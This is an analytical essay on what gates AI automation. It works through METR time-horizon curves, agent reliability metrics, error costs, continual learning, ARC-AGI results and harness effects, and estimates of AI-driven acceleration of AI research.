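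| Steps in the task | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

The table also gives a reason to doubt that jobs would become automatable all at once. An employer who wants 90 percent success can automate 10-step tasks at the first level of reliability, 100-step tasks at the second and 1,000-step tasks at the third. Each tenfold cut in errors makes it practical to automate tasks ten times as long. Many jobs would become automatable together only if their tasks were about the same length.

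This arithmetic holds only if every error makes the whole task fail. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors raises its success rate per step from 99 percent to 99.9 percent. If a program can check each step and let the agent try once more, the chance of failing a step twice is 1 in 10,000, and the agent completes all 100 steps 99 percent of the time. A second try helps this much only if its chance of success doesn't depend on why the first one failed. If the step is beyond the agent's ability, it will fail again.

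### METR's time horizon

Real tasks rarely divide into steps that anyone can count, but METR's time horizons get around this by using human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals to attempt them, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs each AI agent on each task several times. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

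p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80 percent, the expression in brackets is 1/4. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. The first is about 5.5 times the second, so β is about 0.81. The same curve then gives horizons of 9 minutes at 90 percent and 29 seconds at 99 percent.

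METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even the 80 percent horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve, because agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and those failures flatten the fitted curve. In a note on its methods, METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

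The longest horizons are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, none of which took longer than 30 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months.

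The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but one plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal multiples of human time don't always correspond to equal gains in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 METR tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon falls within this 2-to-30-minute range, where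 a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon considerably.

### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Its success rate then halves over every stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive sample does, and the 50 percent horizon h is its half-life:

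p = (1/2)^(t/h).

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(1/2), which comes to 32 percent of h at 80 percent success and 1.4 percent of h at 99 percent. Each additional nine (99.9 percent, 99.99 percent) divides the horizon by ten. For GPT-5, the two curves compare like this:

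| Success rate required | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes |

Ord thought a constant failure rate fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer number to estimate. A constant rate would arise if a task consists of many subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole. It would also mean that agents seldom recover from their mistakes. The people METR tested did better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. About half succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, which at a constant rate implies 6 percent at 12 hours, but more than 20 percent succeeded. Perhaps people are better at catching their earlier mistakes, though Ord notes that mixing strong and weak workers would produce the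 same pattern.

In 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that horizon curves can't establish this either. Suppose half the tasks in a set are easy, with a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. After one hour, 50 percent of attempts are still on track, and after two, 41 percent are. The overall failure rate falls from 50 percent in the first hour to 18 percent in the second, although each task's rate stays the same, because most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed by the second hour.

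Zhao also tested whether a step is equally difficult in a longer task. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. Zhao ran each of 100 chains eight times with 24 steps, and eight times with another 24 steps added to the end. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. This is equivalent to the success rate per step falling from 99.4 to 98.6 percent. A second model's success rate on the first 24 steps fell by 32 percentage points. Much of the effect seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Multiplying a fixed success rate per step can therefore overestimate success on long tasks, at least for small models.

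### Whether failures are random

If failures were random, retrying would easily overcome them wherever someone can recognise a good result. An agent that succeeds half the time would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

METR's data on GPT-5 show why retrying often doesn't work. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, it would solve 50 percent of all the tasks with one attempt at each and 66 percent with five. More attempts would not take it much past 67 percent, because it always fails the remaining third.

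The same pattern holds across METR's data. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases. They calculated that the figure would be about 60 percent if the runs were independent.

Another analysis that Zhao cites measured how long a task can be for an agent to have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. If the failure rate is constant throughout each task, four runs carry the same risk as one task four times as long, so the maximum length should shrink to a quarter. It shrank by a factor of only about 2.4. One explanation is that failures become more likely later in a task. Another is that even the early steps are harder when they are part of a longer task, as in Zhao's experiment. Data that record only whether the agent finished usually can't distinguish between these explanations.

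If an agent always solves a third of the tasks in some job, an employer who can identify those tasks can automate them now, without waiting for the agent's average success rate to rise. Running the agent more often won't help with tasks it always fails, because there it lacks ability rather than reliability in the usual sense.

### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed their account of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into four parts and measure these with twelve metrics.

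| Part | What the metrics cover | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, mix of actions, order of actions and cost over repeated runs | Results vary between runs for every model |
| Robustness | Performance when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the request | Good with faults and formats, uneven with rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results overall, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining both | The overall match has improved, but the separation often has not |
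| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are | Fewer violations, with rare serious ones |

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 tasks from an airline customer-service benchmark. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each request and made its tools fail a fifth of the time. Accuracy climbed steadily over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA.

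To measure how consistent an agent's results are, Rabanser and colleagues take its success rate p on each task and average (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60 percent chance of solving each task scores 0.04. Both have the same accuracy, but a manager could learn which tasks to give the first agent.

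This measure can hide progress, however. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now solves it half the time, its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0, even though it is more useful. The scores for coping with tool faults and new formats had little room to rise because most models were already near the maximum. Two-ninths of the overall score depends on whether an agent takes the same steps and uses the same amount of resources each time. That matters to auditors and accountants, but an agent can do a job well without being consistent in either. The nearly flat overall score is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting barrier than it looks.

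The findings about confidence are harder to explain away. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which results to check. On GAIA, models hadn't noticeably improved at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse at it.

The parts of reliability don't improve together, either. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but often less consistent, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same work, suggests that developers have trained for calibration and safety but not yet for consistency. If so, reliability is several abilities that developers improve separately, and it is unlikely to be the single cause holding back everything else.

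### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Accuracy scores can also hide how often a model guesses. A model that doesn't know a fact can decline to answer or make something up, and a test that counts only correct answers scores a wrong guess the same as no answer.

For example, two models might each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If the first answers 18 of the other 30 incorrectly and leaves the rest blank, about a fifth of its answers are false. If the second answers only one of the 30, also incorrectly, less than 2 percent of its answers are false.

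The second model is safer to rely on even though both models know the same amount. The difference could come from what developers reward in training. A model should always guess if training doesn't penalize wrong answers, but it should learn to decline when unsure if training does. This part of reliability may be fairly easy to improve, but somebody else still has to do the work when a model declines.

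### How reliable a worker has to be

How reliable a worker must be depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose a clerk handles a case for $20 and gets 1 in 100 wrong, and an agent handles it for $1. If nobody checks the results and each mistake costs L dollars, the agent is cheaper, counting both the fee and the expected cost of mistakes, when its success rate is above 0.99 − 19/L.

| Cost of one mistake | Success rate needed to replace this clerk | If the clerk never made mistakes |
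|---|---|---|
| $100 | 80% | 81% |
| $1,000 | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| $10,000 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| $1 million | 99.0% | 99.998% |

An agent can be much less accurate than the clerk it replaces if its mistakes do little harm. Even if they do serious harm, it only needs to be about as accurate as the clerk, not perfect.

If someone checks the agent's work, the success rate it needs depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a reviewer catches every mistake and the clerk redoes the failed cases. Ignoring the clerk's own mistakes, the agent saves money if it succeeds more than 25 percent of the time when a review costs $4, or more than 80 percent when a review costs $15. If reviewing a case takes as long as handling it, the agent can't save money at any success rate, and the employer has to use it unchecked or not at all. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistance and automation.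 Coding assistants spread widely while they were still unreliable because programmers reviewed their suggestions. At the other extreme, US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

As agents improve, they will become reliable enough for different jobs at different times, rather than for all jobs at a single threshold. The first will be jobs where mistakes do little harm or the work is easy to check, and a general rise in reliability will open the others over a long period.

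People are unreliable too. METR mentions research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. By the chain arithmetic, a person with those rates would finish 100 steps without a slip only 37 to 61 percent of the time. Offices function anyway because people notice many of their own mistakes and colleagues catch others. An agent could reach the same standard by getting better at noticing its mistakes, without making fewer of them. Regulators may still hold machines to a higher standard than people. California, for example, barred driverless cars from its freeways even though they injure people less often than human drivers do, according to their operator's figures.

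### Whether reliability comes with general ability

METR's trends suggest that reliability rises along with other capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons but doubled in about the same time, 204 days compared with 207 for the 50 percent horizons. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. When it compared ways of fitting the data, the curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks used the same slope for every model. A shared slope keeps the ratio between the two horizons constant, so both grow at the same rate.

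On that account, reliability delays automation but isn't a separate barrier to it. A four- to sixfold increase takes two to two and a half doublings, or seven to nine months at the latest pace. Under Ord's model, the 99 percent horizon would reach a given length about 22 months after the 50 percent horizon, and each additional nine (99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent) would take another year. Agents could then do jobs that need a 99.99 percent success rate about four years after they could do the same work half the time.

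Rabanser and colleagues answer that capability guarantees reliability only when accuracy is perfect. Below that, two models with equal accuracy can fail in different ways. This is true, and a good reason to measure reliability separately, but reliability may still rise with capability.

A more serious objection comes from work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam draws on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how the company's researchers use agents, and on similar data from Google. He compares the length of task that agents complete with 80 percent success in these data with the length predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. These ratios imply that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes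 at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the predictions did.

Some of that gap may exist because some of the tasks were impossible, an objection Naam's post discusses. If 15 percent were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Under Ord's model, that would make its 80 percent horizon almost four times shorter, which is still far less than the factor of 33.

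The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. If that figure and the 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes describe similar agents, making the tasks about 15 times shorter raises the success rate only from about half to 80 percent. A constant failure rate per minute of work would have put the 80 percent horizon at around 50 minutes. The agents also succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Their failures seem to come less from random slips than from kinds of work they mostly can't do.

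METR's newest tests include a case where reliability can't be the problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks that depend on judgement. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. An agent that designs a good test one time in ten might become dependable with more attempts and better checking, but if it never designs one, developers have to teach it the skill first.

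## Continual learning, novel reasoning and automated AI research as the missing capability

A language model mostly stops learning when its training ends, so if it can't yet design a good test of an AI system, its developers have to teach it. Three of the gating capabilities that people now propose would change this. With continual learning, a model would keep learning on the job and retain what it learned. With novel reasoning, it could handle problems that nobody had prepared it for. With automated AI research, AI systems would take over the developers' job of building the missing skills.

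### Patel's case for learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made the case for continual learning in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them 5 out of 10, and they did not improve, while his human editors kept noticing small things and getting better. A model could pick up his taste after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it had lost this by the next session.

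To show why better instructions wouldn't help, Patel imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argued that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, but that users can teach a model only by rewriting its prompt. Andrej Karpathy set a similar standard that October in an interview that Willison excerpts in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said an agent should be like an employee or intern one could hire, and that no agent met that standard yet.

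Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, because models couldn't build up the workplace knowledge that makes employees useful. Continual learning would remove that limit in every office job at once. Copies of one model could also work in many jobs and pool what they learned, which no group of people can do. Patel thought such a system might quickly become superintelligent without further advances in methods.

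Pooling would help less than this suggests if much of what people learn at work is specific to one job. An editor who learns what amuses one podcast's listeners, for example, learns little that a tax accountant can use. Most of Patel's examples are of this kind, so they are stronger evidence for his claim that models make poor employees than for his claim about superintelligence.

He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office jobs as easily as people do. In December 2025, again for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared continual learning with learning a task from examples in the prompt, which GPT-3 could do in 2020 and which still needs work. He expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years. He therefore didn't expect runaway gains for whoever made progress first. If he is right, continual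 learning will unlock other work gradually.

### Notes and long contexts as substitutes

The usual reply is that a model doesn't need to change if it can read about its past. Its context window, the text it can take in at once, may hold months of correspondence, and it can keep notes on the rest. Patel objected that summaries leave out what people know but can't easily write down. Even in programming, where most things are in writing, the coding agent Claude Code would undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it.

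In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Daniel Miessler attributed the trouble to Patel's inexperience with the tools. A skilled user can store more preferences in them, but is then doing part of the model's learning for it.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a better answer in a comment under Patel's June essay. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning could do the same, using feedback from colleagues and the model's own judgement of its work. AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but Greenblatt sees both as differences of degree, and already shrinking. He thought some extra training would have solved Patel's podcast problems, and that companies hadn't made such training easy to use.

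Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main obstacle. In mid-2025, AI systems did worse than programmers given three hours for a task, which he attributed to weak general ability and poor skills as agents. Later progress mostly supports his view. Agents can now finish software tasks that take a person a working week, and they improved through better models and tools, without anything like the learning an employee does on the job. However, these tasks come with complete descriptions, and Patel was writing about jobs that nobody can fully describe.

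By 2026 researchers had begun to test learning across tasks directly. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts a system as learning whether it changes the model's parameters or only what it stores outside the model, such as notes. More than 50 industry experts wrote the exam's 16,125 grading criteria and its 120 "ladders", each a series of five different assignments in which knowledge from one helps with others. The ladders cover 89 professional roles. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) includes tasks ranging from software to forecasting epidemics and demand. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research projects and measures whether experience changes where they start, what they explore and how well they finish.

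To measure what a model gained from experience on a ladder of assignments, researchers need to compare its scores on the last assignment with and without its memory of the earlier ones. A high score alone isn't enough to show learning, since a strong model might have done just as well without that experience.

### An ability profile with a zero in it

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its mental abilities. The paper scores an AI out of 100%, with 10 percentage points for each of ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of factor analysis of human test scores.

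| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

To test storage, an examiner might tell a model how a user likes replies written, then check much later whether it still follows that preference without a reminder. In other tests, the model must recall the gist of a story or the layout of a design. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks the score into parts, and both models scored zero on every part. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the totals are well below what the best models could score now.

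In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights, asking whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions could count as generally intelligent. He says such models use long contexts and stored documents to "fake persistence".

The gain from better memory depends on how one combines the scores. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' rule, a perfect score for storage would raise GPT-5 from 57 to 67 percent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten ability scores. A single zero makes this mean zero, so perfect storage would raise GPT-5 from 0 to about 61 percent. The second rule makes memory look like a gating capability, but only because it treats every ability as essential. Neither calculation can show whether a model with a good memory would become better at vision or planning.

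### One ARC puzzle and the theory behind it

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. He argued that a high score on a fixed task shows only skill, which developers can give a system by training it on enough practice data or by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's developers did for chess. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

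Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid of coloured squares before and after a change. Suppose that in one example green squares form a closed loop on a black background, and the black squares inside turn yellow. In another, the loop has a gap, and nothing changes. The rule must be to turn black squares yellow if they are completely enclosed by green, because the second example rules out simpler rules such as colouring every black square next to a green one. The solver then gets a new grid and has to get every square of the result right.

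Solving an ARC puzzle takes no knowledge beyond basic ideas like inside and outside. Every puzzle has its own rule, and ARC Prize keeps some puzzles private, so memorising published answers doesn't help much. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles in the benchmark's first version, and between them solved every one.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 replaced them with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. People can complete all of the games.

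| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3, 2020: 0% | Early version of o3, December 2024: 76%, or 88% with far more computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Released version of o3, May 2025: 3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), standard setup | Best models, March 2026: under 1% | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026: 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), adapted setup | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 99.9% | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: 100% |

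*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports the 3 percent figure, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports the result under 1 percent. The November scores appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The first test lasted five years, while the third lasted six months if one accepts the adapted setup.

### Why the setup mattered so much

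A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company, and it carries over only the notes the model writes from one request to the next. The adapted harness uses features provided by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of a conversation when it gets too long, which is called compaction.

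ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapted harness, it hardly mattered how much the model reasoned. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra could nearly always work out a game's rules, but that under the standard harness it kept losing what it had worked out. Earlier models show the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction let GPT-5.6 Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official table had got past the first. The developers of Strands Agents,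 a toolkit for building agents, report a score of 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 with their harness, compared with an official score of 30 percent.

It isn't obvious which score is fairer. People remember their own thoughts as they play the games, so the adapted harness is closer to the conditions people were tested under. But the standard harness is the same for all models, and it tests whether a model can tell what is worth writing down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard harness.

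ARC Prize also counts moves, because Chollet's theory is about how much experience a system needs. It had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games, but in the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. However, the run that scored 99.9 percent on the 55 private games cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

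After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize called Astra's result on its own test a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, since the test's games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

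### What followed when each version fell

A version of o3, one of the first reasoning models, did very well on ARC-AGI-1, and reasoning models also brought faster progress in mathematics and on Epoch AI's general index. These gains did not quickly extend to paid work. Ten months after the ARC-AGI-1 result, the best agent still failed nearly all of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Success on ARC-AGI-1 also did not carry over to the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where o3 scored 3 percent, though the o3 that OpenAI released differed slightly from the version that did well on ARC-AGI-1.

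Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose over the same months in which agents got much better at freelance projects, software and mathematics. Because they all improved together, the timing can't show whether progress in any one of them helped the others.

ARC-AGI-3 provides a clearer test, because success in research mathematics came before success on the benchmark's games. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades, when OpenAI was trying to explain the model's low score on the games. A model could therefore solve a famous open problem without much of the ability that the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 measures.

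Astra also did better than Sol in other areas. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that scores rose from 78.5 to 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, and from 30.3 to 42.4 percent on the harder ExploitGym. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, any of which could have raised all of these scores. The gains were also uneven. The Chinese commentator 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), contrasts Astra's 97.6 percent on very hard mathematics with its 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which imitates office procedures. If Astra had the one missing ability, it should not have failed more than half of the office tasks.

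### AI research as a route to every other ability

Automated AI research is a different kind of candidate because it would unlock other capabilities indirectly. A model that does AI research well may still have a poor memory and be unable to fold laundry, but it could help invent the methods that give its successors both abilities. The claim that it unlocks the rest is therefore only a claim that the remaining research would take less time if machines did it.

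*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop where experts disagreed about what the growing use of AI in research meant. Some saw it as a sign that full automation and very rapid progress were coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

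Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

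METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. AI has mostly sped up human researchers, since it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. The researchers METR interviewed described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

Outsiders can't check the central judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR took no payment and said what it had to leave out, which is a reason to trust its account of what it saw, but readers still can't check its interpretation.

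The result surprised well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much faster the researchers became

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling a company's overall progress takes far more than doubling its researchers' speed. Capability grows through larger training runs and better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

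Better methods need researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, these matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour. Sustaining that pace takes even more because the easy ideas run out sooner, and Cotra roughly estimates that it takes ten times the labour. That is equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work each day, and it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

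Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli's model uses slightly different weights, with progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Tripling progress then takes 7.4 times the labour if computing power for experiments is fixed, but only three times the labour if computing power also triples. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for the extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but computing power used for experiments is a separate input.

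The choice matters for the forecast. If AI accounts for 80 percent of an acceleration to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times that rate. If AI accounts for half, the figure is about 1.45 times, and further gains depend on how many chips the company can buy as well as on how good its models are.

### What research can't hurry

Some abilities also need data or results that take time to arrive. Suppose that teaching a model a new kind of work takes ten months of research and six months of waiting to see how its decisions turned out. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total drops from sixteen months to seven, a speedup of only about 2.3 times.

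In June 2025, Patel pointed out that an agent learning to do office work on a computer may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and that, unlike with text, there was no large stock of recorded computer use to train on. METR's figures come largely from tasks whose success is easy to check. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it's unclear how far it applies to messier work.

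However, researchers could find methods that need less data. Greenblatt argued that a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would quickly become vastly superhuman on existing computers, since leading models already train with at least as much computation as a brain performs in decades. A shortage of data is therefore partly a research problem that automated researchers could work on. They would still have to wait for some results, such as whether a new drug helps patients.

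### Whether progress on one carried the others

Continual learning has barely been tried at the level Patel describes, so there is little evidence of what it would bring, but there is better evidence of what can happen without it. In Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, GPT-5's total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's, and the mathematics score rose from 4 to the maximum of 10, although neither model could store anything new. The lack of long-term memory may still be what keeps models out of jobs, but it didn't stop their other abilities, taken together, from improving.

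The two ARC-AGI-3 setups come closest to an experiment, because ARC Prize changed the harness but not the model. Keeping Astra's reasoning between requests raised its best score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. A limited kind of memory therefore did improve another ability, or at least let the model use reasoning it already had. But this memory only has to last for one game, and many coding agents already had something like it, so there is no reason to expect the same jump in software. A higher ARC score also doesn't have to mean the model is better at other tasks, since the same model got both scores.

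Only METR's assessment estimates how much of a broad improvement the candidate itself caused. Better research methods can raise many abilities together, and a general index would reflect that. The index can't show whether automated research has produced an ability that models lacked altogether, and continual learning would be a good test of that. Patel gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, replied that they agreed about nearly everything else, but gave even odds by the end of 2028. The writer expected that once AI could outdo the best programmers, it would speed up research so much that continual learning would arrive within the same year.
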